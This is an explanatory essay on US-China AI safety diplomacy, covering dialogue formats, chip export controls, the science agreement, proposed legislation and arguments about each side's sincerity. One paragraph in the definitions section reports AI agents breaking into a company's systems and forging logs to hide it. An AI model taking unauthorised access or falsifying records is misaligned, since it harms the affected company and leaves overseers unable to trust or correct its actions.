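# Chinese proposals for AI safety cooperation and the American response

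## The question and the terms needed to answer it

China and the United States are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence, and since 2023 both have proposed ways to make it safer. Critics of American policy say that China has repeatedly offered to cooperate on AI safety and that the United States has refused. Others reply that Beijing made these offers mainly to get American chips and a higher standing in the world. A third camp thinks the two governments could do some narrow technical work together whatever their motives.

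People in this argument often misunderstand each other because "offer", "refuse" and "safety" can each mean several things. Newspapers can report a speech to the United Nations, a professor's essay or a letter from a Chinese minister to an American counterpart as "China proposes". Of the three, only the letter clearly makes an offer that the US government could refuse.

### Risks, models and chips

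An existential risk from AI is the risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. This is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, which *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, adopts. A 2022 US law, quoted in *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), uses a narrower definition that counts only human extinction.

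Catastrophic risk is the wider class of very large harms, which need not be existential. Scholars have no single precise definition of it, and Congress settled for events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization" on a global scale. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed ten million people, that would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive. A government can worry a great deal about such attacks and hardly at all about extinction. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) mentions a warning from US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that attackers could use AI against American banks at scale. Bessent was not taking a position on human extinction, and a Chinese official who warns about terrorists using AI isn't necessarily taking one either.

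Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. According to The Indian Express' *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety talks*, nearly 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and forged logs to hide what they had done. This was a mild case of loss of control, caused by agents that were capable but not superhuman and that nobody was watching closely enough.

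"Human control" often refers to something other than preventing loss of control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after the Trump-Xi summit of November 2026, Bessent announced that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation. Such a rule limits what commanders may delegate to a machine, whereas loss of control concerns machines doing things that nobody delegated to them. A state could follow the rule strictly and still be careless about its AI laboratories. At the same meeting, Xi told Trump that AI should remain "under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He could therefore have meant the military use of AI, its development in laboratories or both.

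Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a Chinese proposal translated as being about "AI security" may concern accidents, hackers, political stability or all three.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In May 2026, Singer's examples were Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which had found software vulnerabilities that experts had missed for decades. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) explains that the Trump administration says "super intelligence", or SI, where most people say AI. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more intelligent than any human. When American officials announce talks on SI, they mean the talks that Beijing calls an AI dialogue.

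Frontier models need large numbers of specialised chips, and American firms design the best ones. Export controls are the US rules that restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. In November 2026 the best chip that Chinese firms could buy under licence was the H200, a second-tier product from the American chipmaker Nvidia. Washington was also moving to stop them from renting better chips in data centres abroad. "Chips for safety" means a trade, proposed or only suspected, in which Washington eases these controls and Beijing makes AI safety commitments in return.

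### Who can speak for a government

Official dialogue, or Track 1, means talks between government officials. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together scholars, former officials and company staff, who cannot commit their governments to anything. Track 1.5 is a mixture of the two. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, cite a count of eight Track 1.5 and Track 2 meetings on AI between 2022 and the spring of 2024, only two of which dealt specifically with the safety and governance of frontier AI. The two analysts, who work at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, see such meetings as groundwork for official talks, or as a stopgap when official talks stop. One long-running series, between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, has produced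 a shared glossary of AI terms, which is useful but not binding.

The line between official and unofficial dialogue is not always clear, though. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, co-chairs an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI, and a source told Reuters in 2026 that he was sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals for the official one. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, used the Munich Security Conference that year to urge cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI. Her appeal was not in itself a Chinese government offer, since she no longer holds that office. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter that collected Chinese scholars' opinions around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing, warns that such views are not official policy, even if they help to shape the debate in China.

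No single US agency is responsible for AI talks with China. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side at the first official US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, and the Commerce Department also took part. In 2026 the Treasury took over under Secretary Bessent, who already led the American side in trade negotiations with China. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, stays in contact with China's science minister.

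Commerce also matters because it licenses the chips. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that when CNBC asked Bessent about approvals for the H200, he said he had no knowledge of them and that such decisions belonged to Commerce. So Bessent talks to the Chinese about AI safety but does not sign the chip licences, and a new chip rule from Commerce is not necessarily a response to anything Beijing has raised with him. The departments' roles do overlap, however. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Treasury and the State Department helped draft the chip curbs of November 2026.

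China sent officials from six bodies to Geneva. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the delegation. The other five bodies were the Ministry of Science and Technology, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency), the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator, which also polices AI services) and the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. The Party office matters because the Party sets China's foreign policy and the Foreign Ministry carries it out.

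In 2026 the Chinese lead also went to the trade negotiators. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent in New York in September for economic talks, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one line at the end of its account. In a statement carried in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's Commerce Ministry called this the first China-US dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism. The two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva, outside that mechanism. Fortune (2025) reported that He Lifeng's team at the 2025 tariff talks included vice ministers of commerce and finance, who were there for their trade experience. Before the New York talks, Reuters' sources had named another possible leader for the Chinese side, Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Party's top committee who coordinates policy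 on technology, AI and semiconductors.

All this affects what a statement can be used as evidence for. Shortly before those talks, the Cyberspace Administration publicly warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks". The warning is decent evidence of what a Chinese regulator worries about, or at least wants people to think it worries about, but it doesn't show that China had asked the United States for anything.

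### Four questions for any proposal

The same test can serve for every episode in the record, whichever government moved first:

1. To whom did the proposer address it?
2. What did it ask for?
3. What did the proposer want in return?
4. Was the answer yes, no, silence or a counter-proposal?

Suppose a Chinese vice minister tells a conference in Nairobi that all countries should inform one another of serious AI accidents. The American delegate makes no comment, and a year goes by. That does not mean Washington refused an offer, because the vice minister made only a general appeal. She was addressing nearly two hundred governments, none of which had to reply, and she named no office, date or procedure that an American official could have accepted. She may still have been sincere, and her speech may have made a later offer easier.

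Suppose that she writes to the US Secretary of State instead. She proposes that one named office in each capital call the other within two days of any AI accident that shuts down a hospital or a power grid, and she suggests a first meeting in March. If she gets no reply for a year, it is fair to say that Washington refused.

Suppose the letter also says that China will open the telephone line once the United States licenses a certain chip, and Washington refuses. An outsider can't tell from the refusal alone whether the Americans objected to the telephone line or to licensing the chip. If they then offer to open the line without licensing the chip, that suggests they objected to the licence. It is also a counter-proposal, which Beijing can accept or reject.

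Or suppose she sends a ten-page draft declaration with an article that would make a United Nations body the judge of every accident. The Americans refuse to sign it but invite her experts to visit in April to talk about accidents. They have rejected a text but agreed to talks, so a critic who reports only the refusal would be accurate but misleading.

Both governments have behaved like this. China declined to sign an American-sponsored declaration on military AI in 2023, yet a year later, as Camp and Bachman point out, it agreed with the United States to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Trump telling a summit of Pacific leaders in November 2026 that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. But he met Xi the same day, and by the Chinese account they promised more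 cooperation on AI.

The same questions apply to American proposals. Before the September talks, a Reuters source described an American idea that AI laboratories in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The idea had an obvious addressee and a fairly definite request, so Beijing's handling of it belongs in the record as much as any American reply to China.

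### Where the positions part

The disagreement starts with what counts as a Chinese offer to the United States. China's best-known text is the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a statement of principles for governing AI internationally, with the United Nations at the centre. Someone who counts such statements as offers will find a much longer list than someone who counts only requests that Beijing put to Washington, and will probably blame a different side for the lack of cooperation.

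Accounts differ on why official talks lapsed for about two years after Geneva. Geopolitechs describes the second Trump administration as lukewarm about restarting them and more interested in chips. Singer, who works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, puts more of the blame on the Geneva meeting itself, where in his view the two delegations came to discuss different things. Talks can also lapse because neither side proposes another meeting. Showing that one side refused to continue would require evidence that the other proposed a second meeting and was turned down.

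Singer says that China staffed its Geneva delegation with foreign policy experts who wanted chip export controls lifted. Geopolitechs interprets the same delegation as an attempt to steady the whole relationship, much as earlier climate talks had done. The list of delegates is consistent with both readings. The Chinese side objected to American restrictions at Geneva, but governments use such meetings to complain about many things. The objection was a bargaining demand only if China made its cooperation depend on easing the restrictions, and the evidence would have to show that it did. By November 2026, Bessent was saying that Chinese firms had ordered few of the H200s they were allowed to buy. This is weak evidence that chips had become less useful in bargaining, because he had good reason to say so and firms reluctant to buy a second-tier chip might still want a first-tier one.

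The hardest disagreement is over whether China means what it says about extreme risk. Singer thinks the concern has become real on both sides, and he points to the Shanghai AI Lab, which has built its own tests for the most dangerous capabilities. A sceptic can answer that tests and warnings require little sacrifice, and that better evidence would be a Chinese developer holding back a model, or a regulator making it do so. Chinese officials have a similar doubt about the United States. Singer told Reuters that they have asked whether Washington regulates its own most advanced models enough.

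## The case that Washington has refused

Most people who blame Washington for the lack of cooperation on AI safety would accept an argument like this one:

1. China has made standing offers to talk about AI safety, and these include the United States.
2. Washington has answered with silence, exclusion or new controls.
3. The reason American officials give is that they have to win a race against China.
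4. So the main obstacle to cooperation is American.

Chinese state media have been making this case since at least the Geneva meeting of May 2024. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reports the Chinese Foreign Ministry saying that China was willing to strengthen communication on AI with the rest of the world, "including the US". The newspaper's own summary was that China "is open to cooperation, yet US hegemony undermines bilateral, global efforts". Lü Xiang, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the newspaper that Washington restricts key AI technologies because it treats AI as an area of strategic competition, while China still hopes to cooperate.

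Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, makes the case more gently. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), written shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, she says China "has repeatedly demonstrated that it is open" to talking with other countries about AI governance and safety. She thinks talk of "winning the AI race" has taken over American policy discussions. If officials see every advance in AI as one side's gain and the other's loss, she argues, safety cooperation becomes politically difficult just when both sides need it most. She therefore asks Washington for "a shift in mindset".

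Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reached a similar view after having supported the chip controls in 2023. Following an eight-day book tour of China in 2026, he argued in *The New York Times* that the controls had failed and that the two countries should negotiate over AI safety, as Washington and Moscow once did over nuclear weapons. He told The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, that friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect little Chinese interest in safety, but that people kept bringing it up before he did. He said some American officials "assert with total confidence that they can't talk to China" because China doesn't care about safety.

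Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* lists Mallaby and the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman among a growing number of people who want the two governments to cooperate. News coverage can give the impression that only China wants to, as in the Euronews headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

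### Refusing to talk and refusing to bargain

These writers don't all accuse Washington of the same thing. Mallaby mainly complains that American officials gave up on talks too easily. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 student essay from China Focus, says that cooperation between the governments collapsed under the second Trump administration, while researchers in the two countries kept working together. Its writer, Yaqi Li, thought there might be no bilateral framework for AI while Trump was in office.

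The scholars in Global Times complained that the Americans came to the talks while keeping, and planning to extend, their restrictions on Chinese AI. They could not easily claim that Washington had refused to talk, since the talks had just taken place. Global Times offers some evidence for the complaint, noting that US officials had told reporters beforehand that they expected no concrete agreements or offers of cooperation. Mallaby has some sympathy with the complaint. He would keep the chip controls for now but consider loosening them as a "sweetener" for a safety deal.

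The charge that Washington won't talk applies at most to the two years after the Geneva meeting. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue, and their officials discussed AI in September.

The charge that Washington won't bargain could still be true, because a government can attend many meetings without conceding anything. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls a "grand bargain" on AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, but he doesn't blame Washington for this.

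### The safety institute network

Critics can also point to steps the United States took, or tried to take, that limited where American and Chinese experts could work together. One was the creation of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced models and study their dangers. The network's mission statement (2024) lists members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China.

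China was the obvious absentee from the San Francisco meeting. Two months earlier, Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary and one of the hosts, told the Associated Press that she and her colleagues were still working out which other scientists might come. In the same interview, carried by ABC News as *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, she said that every country ought to be able to work together to keep AI away from nuclear weapons and bioterrorism, which suggests she wasn't against all cooperation with China.

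China stayed outside the network, so it had no part in the joint work on testing and standards. But the network didn't forbid its members to work with Chinese scientists, and outsiders did not regard China's absence as final. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a think-tank report from before the launch, treats the "possible inclusion of China" as an open question.

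It also isn't clear whom China would have sent. Its closest equivalent to a safety institute, a coalition of research bodies called the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, started only in February 2025, according to China Focus. To call this a refusal of China, one would want evidence that Beijing asked to join or send observers and that the members turned it down. Even then, the members would have refused only one format, since governments in a group of friendly states regularly negotiate with countries outside it.

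### The science and technology agreement

The renewal of the US-China science and technology agreement is better evidence for the critics, because the agreement is between the two governments and the Americans asked for the cuts. It has been the framework for official scientific cooperation since 1979. The two countries signed a renewed version in Beijing on 13 December 2024, after more than a year of negotiation.

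*The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, by two China specialists at the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies three main changes in the new agreement, all of which the United States had sought. One protects visiting scientists from arbitrary detention, another sets up a way to exchange government data, and the third drastically narrows the agreement's scope. The old agreement explicitly covered universities and students as well as governments, and people generally understood it to encourage work in every academic field. The new one covers only work between governments in the hard sciences.

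The revised US-China science and technology agreement leaves out AI. The State Department said that the agreement covers only basic research and does not help to develop "critical and emerging technologies", according to ABC News' *US updates a science and technology pact with China*. A fuller version of the same Associated Press story, The Watch's *U.S. updates science pact with PRC to reflect security threats*, includes AI and quantum computing among those technologies. Technological projects with China now also need advance approval within the US government, according to China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a legal specialist's commentary.

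The United States and China still cooperate on plenty of ordinary science. A State Department official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) gave earthquake sensor data as an example. *Sino-U.S. Tech Pact Renewed* (Lan, 2024), an article in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, adds climate, oceanography, geology, and data on influenza and air quality.

It is harder to say whether joint work on AI safety could survive. McKenzie (2024), in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*, writes that the agreement excludes work related to *developing* critical technologies. An American and a Chinese agency might still be able to test whether a chatbot would help someone make a nerve agent, since they wouldn't be developing the chatbot. But "related to" is loose, and an official who had to approve the project in advance might well refuse.

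Losing the agreement's cover does not itself ban universities and companies from cooperating. CSIS points out that, in Washington's view, the old agreement had only ever governed official work. China IPR replies that private researchers most need the cover because they are often more vulnerable than officials when relations worsen.

The renewal therefore shows that Washington deliberately kept AI out of the main framework for official science with China, but not that it refused to deal with AI elsewhere. The two governments could still make a separate arrangement for AI, and in September 2026 they agreed on one. The State Department's explanation in 2024 was about security and research integrity, including its "significant concerns" about China's national strategies for science and technology. Those concerns overlap with worries about a race but are somewhat different.

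### Senator Hawley's bill

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, went much further in a bill he introduced on 29 January 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would make it a crime for Americans to do AI research in China, or anywhere "in collaboration with" a Chinese university, laboratory, company or government body. It would also forbid them to send research information to these institutions or receive it from them.

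An organisation that broke the rule would face a fine of up to $100 million, and an individual up to $1 million. Offenders would also lose their federal contracts and grants, and could get no federal financial assistance for five years.

The bill makes no exception for safety research. It defines research as systematic study aimed at fuller scientific knowledge, which includes studying how AI systems go wrong. An American professor who wrote a paper with colleagues at Tsinghua on how to stop AI agents from deceiving people would be breaking the law. Officials could presumably still discuss AI policy with Beijing, but they'd have to be careful about exchanging test results.

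Hawley's purpose was economic. He says in his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* that American economic superiority "means cutting China off from American ingenuity". His critics also argued in economic terms. Gupta and Reddie (2025) warned in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that the bill might damage American technical dominance instead of protecting it.

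The Senate referred Hawley's bill to the Judiciary Committee the day he introduced it. WTFVote's legislative tracker page, *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), lists no later action. Because the bill hasn't passed, it isn't American policy and forbids nothing. It may have made some researchers nervous, but it is mainly evidence of what one senator wanted.

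### The new mission of the US AI Safety Institute

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the Trump administration was turning the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute would have been the natural partner for Chinese safety testers.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gives CAISI a mission that treats foreign AI mostly as a threat or a competitor. CAISI is to assess the capabilities of "adversary AI systems", look for back doors in them, and track international competition. It is also to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards".

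But CAISI kept much of the technical work and still tests models for risks involving cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Xiao names the first two as concerns that China and the United States share, and Raimondo had said much the same about bioterrorism. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes a statement welcoming the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". The new mission neither requires nor forbids work with Chinese testers. A Chinese official who read it could reasonably conclude that CAISI wasn't looking for Chinese partners, but its staff could compare testing methods with Chinese counterparts if the White House wanted them to.

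The government's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. According to China Focus, it directs agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Unlike Hawley's bill, the plan is policy, but it concerns who shapes international rules and doesn't by itself bar joint safety research.

### How well the argument holds up

The claim about the race is partly right. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea back to the Biden administration, where some officials came to believe that whoever first built human-level AI would gain lasting dominance. But not all of them concluded that they should avoid China. Tarun Chhabra, whom Transformer names among the people who moved into White House technology posts, co-chaired the American delegation in Geneva.

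American officials have also given reasons other than the race. Some of Mallaby's friends told him that they would have been happy to negotiate if China had cared about catastrophic risk, and others said that they had tried and found China untrustworthy. They may be mistaken, as Mallaby thinks, and he points out that Washington made deals with Khrushchev, whom it hardly trusted. But he readily admits that he based his own impression of China on about 30 conversations, and his Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except going faster.

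Washington no longer answers China's proposals with silence. In September 2026 it agreed to an official dialogue and an incident channel. In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It is still unclear how much will come of this. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

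Xiao has moved some way from the simple charge that China offers cooperation and America refuses it. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, published in September, Xiao (2026) grants that Washington has shown "a strong interest" in discussing the risks of frontier AI, and that many of the proposed items come from the Americans because Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue. She still objects that Washington imposes sanctions and export controls while asking for talks, and she suggests that neither side should announce new restrictions just before a meeting. This is a reasonable complaint about American behaviour, but it is very different from the charge that America refuses to cooperate.

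The case depends mostly on the claim that China made standing offers, since without them Washington had nothing to refuse. Xiao argues that China has been open, citing policy documents, governance initiatives and the work of Chinese experts in international discussions. These are signs of willingness, but none is a request that an American official had to answer.

The critics' best evidence would be a dated Chinese request that Washington rejected or ignored, such as one for a second official meeting after Geneva. If the records showed that Washington asked for that meeting and Beijing put it off, or that Beijing would come only if the chip controls were open to negotiation, the charge of refusal would mostly fail for those two years. Critics could still say that Washington narrowed official scientific cooperation in 2024 and did little to replace it until 2026. The science and technology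 agreement supports that more modest complaint fairly well.

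## The case that Beijing's offers were not mainly about safety

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Chris McGuire agrees with Washington's critics that the Chinese government has long wanted a dialogue on AI safety. But McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, doubts that Beijing wants it for the sake of safety. He thinks Beijing hopes to use the talks to get technology it needs to catch up with the United States, and has little intention of making serious commitments or keeping them. If he is right, Washington may have been sensible to turn down China's offers, even if there were many.

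McGuire estimates that China is about eight months behind the United States in AI and says its leaders think they can catch up. He argues that a government in that position will worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists getting hold of a model. It will also dislike any agreement that limits what it can build, since the limit might keep it in second place. McGuire, once the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia, reports that leading Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They also think Soviet concessions to the Americans contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

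Chinese leaders could believe all this and still fear bioweapons. McGuire says both countries have an interest in stopping the release of models with certain dangerous capabilities, but he thinks Beijing cares more about catching up.

Two months before the Geneva meeting, Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, predicted that Beijing would trade its "purported cooperation on AI safety" for easier access to American technology and data (*Cooperate or Compete?*, Force Distance Times, 2024). They expected Beijing to then sign agreements that held back American AI, break them, and demand further concessions for keeping them. Washington hasn't made that trade, so most of the prediction remains untested.

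### Talks that change nothing

China could also gain from talks even if it never got any chips. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, describes this hawkish view in the newsletter ChinaTalk, though he doesn't share its conclusion. Long negotiations delay changes to the status quo, and Beijing likes the status quo in some fields. During the talks, it can present itself as a responsible power and put off binding rules. For example, if American officials postponed a chip rule by six months because of upcoming talks, Chinese companies would have six more months under the old rule. Xiao Qian proposed that neither government announce restrictions just before a meeting, and a hawk would see that as a way to secure such delays.

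But Kimmel says that both governments may have reasons to hold talks without acting on them, such as wanting something friendly to announce after a bad-tempered summit. The prospect of talks also didn't delay the main chip rule of 2026, which the US Commerce Department released three days before Trump and Xi met in November.

Hawks also worry that the two sides would sign the same sentence and mean different things by it. Kimmel's example is the phrase "secure and controllable", which Xi used in a speech in July 2026. It can mean protecting the people who use AI, or protecting China's technology industry and national security from foreigners. If both governments promised to keep the AI in their power grids "secure and controllable", American engineers might take this to mean that the operators can always switch the system off, while Chinese officials might take it to mean that no American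 company can switch it off, and order the grid to use Huawei chips. Each side would have kept its promise as it understood it, but the agreement would have done little about loss of control.

Negotiators can fix vague wording by defining their terms, though, and it isn't only a Chinese habit. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 is also vague. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

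### Earlier promises and an unanswered call

During Xi's state visit to the United States in 2015, the two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give their companies an advantage. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable. It covered only theft with a commercial purpose, and neither government trusted the other to judge the purpose. A Chinese hacker who copied the designs for an American jet engine could say he was spying for the air force. An AI agreement could fail in the same way. If both countries promised never to "knowingly" let a company release a model that helps people build weapons, they would soon be arguing about what each government had known.

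In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China responded by suspending climate talks and several military and law enforcement dialogues. The climate talks had nothing to do with Taiwan, so their suspension is good evidence that Beijing will cut off cooperation in one field to punish Washington over a dispute in another.

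The unanswered call came in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had drifted across the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for crises, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel fears that calls on an AI hotline could also go unanswered. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital network during a dispute over Taiwan, the Americans might call to explain that it was an accident and find that nobody picked up.

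Washington has broken off contact too. It postponed Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing over the balloon. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) dates the standstill in the official AI dialogue to Trump's return to office in 2025, after which the second round never got onto the agenda. It doesn't say whether Beijing pressed for a meeting.

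De la Bruyère and Picarsic have a longer list of broken promises. Their North Korean example is probably the closest to AI safety, because it concerns a security commitment that China had voted for. Beijing insists that it abides by United Nations sanctions on North Korea, yet in 2022 the G7, the EU and three other countries asked it, without success, to stop helping banned oil products get in. In their nuclear power example, China agreed in 2006 to build its programme around a reactor from the American company Westinghouse, and over the next decade, they write, entities tied to the Chinese government stole the company's designs and data. That is a reason to be careful about sharing technology, but it matters less for an agreement that involves no sharing. Their climate example is weaker, because although China kept building coal plants after making climate pledges, this breaks a pledge only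 if the pledge ruled the plants out.

This history is a decent argument for agreements that each side can check, and against relying on a hotline in a crisis, but it doesn't show whether China made its AI offers to get chips.

### Chips for safety

Most of the evidence comes from the Geneva meeting. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) reported soon afterward that Beijing seemed to have voiced frustration over American chip controls, though neither side had disclosed the full details. McGuire says more bluntly that the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about the controls. He adds that Chinese companies and leaders have repeatedly called the controls the biggest constraint on China's AI development, so they had an obvious motive for raising them.

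Singer says that Washington rejected a trade of chips for safety in 2024, and he wants it to do so again. But neither he nor McGuire describes a Chinese offer of a specific safety measure in exchange for a specific chip. The only thing Washington clearly refused to do in 2024 was ease its controls.

Trading chips for safety commitments would in any case be risky for Washington. It can't take chips back once they are in a Chinese data centre, but Beijing could drop a commitment at any time, and McGuire thinks the United States couldn't verify one anyway. The chips would also speed up Chinese AI, which might make the safety problem worse.

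McGuire's alternative is "maximum pressure", in which Washington would close the loopholes in its export controls while holding talks with China only on safety. He thinks this could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both countries, and it would keep to them because it would expect the United States to catch any cheating with its superior models.

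China may react to this plan in the opposite way. Kimmel observes that it now seems to be racing for nuclear parity with the United States instead of negotiating limits while it is behind, and he considers this the better parallel for AI. If Chinese strategists believe that arms control protects whoever is ahead, as McGuire says they do, a bigger American lead could make them less willing to sign an agreement.

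It is unclear whether Xi asked Trump for chips at their Beijing summit in May 2026, because American officials gave conflicting accounts, which the Fudan analysts collected. On 14 May the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said that chip controls were "not a major topic of discussion". The next day Trump said that the subject "didn't come up", and then that it "did come up" and that "something could happen on that". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said afterwards that it would be "dumb" to sell America's cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and leap ahead. None of them mentioned a Chinese safety commitment in exchange for chips.

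The Fudan analysts call chips the "most practically consequential and readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI dialogue. McGuire could cite that sentence to support his argument, although scholars at a Chinese university can't commit their government.

### Chip sales and chip rules in 2026

Washington had already eased its chip export controls slightly, on conditions unrelated to AI safety. In January 2026 it allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, provided that the US government got a share of the revenue and the chips passed through the United States for testing. Reuters reported during the May summit that about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had approval to buy up to 75,000 chips each.

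Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by late May. Trump said this was because the Chinese "want to develop their own". The Fudan analysts put more blame on the American conditions, which made people in China worry about tampering and hidden back doors. Six months later Bessent was still talking about a "paucity of orders", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. If Beijing had entered the AI talks mainly to get chips, it would probably have shown more interest in the ones on sale.

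But Chinese companies could also rent better Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that such renting would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. Under its new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, an older model than the H200, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Data centres that share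 work count together, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, so a company can't escape the rule by spreading its work across linked sites. The department also began requiring licences for advanced chips shipped to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Some operators that already rent out this much computing power have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

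The rule could hurt Chinese AI developers. A source told Reuters that Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer that relies on overseas data centres, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to them entirely. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Bloomberg that export controls upset Beijing more than practically anything "other than maybe Taiwan".

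The Treasury, which leads the AI talks with China, also directed the drafting of the rule together with the National Security Council, according to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten. McGuire wants a dialogue that never touches export controls, but this will be hard to arrange when Bessent deals with both the talks and the controls.

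Beijing objected at once. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesman saying that the rule went against "common understandings" between the two sides. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and asked Washington to settle the matter through consultation.

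Bloomberg's account, carried by The Business Times, describes a tacit bargain behind these complaints. Washington was supposed to hold off on new technology restrictions, and China was supposed to keep supplying the United States with critical minerals. This somewhat weakens the sceptics' case. Beijing can already bargain over chips with minerals that American industry badly needs, without bringing in AI safety, though it could still use both.

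### The quarrel over distillation

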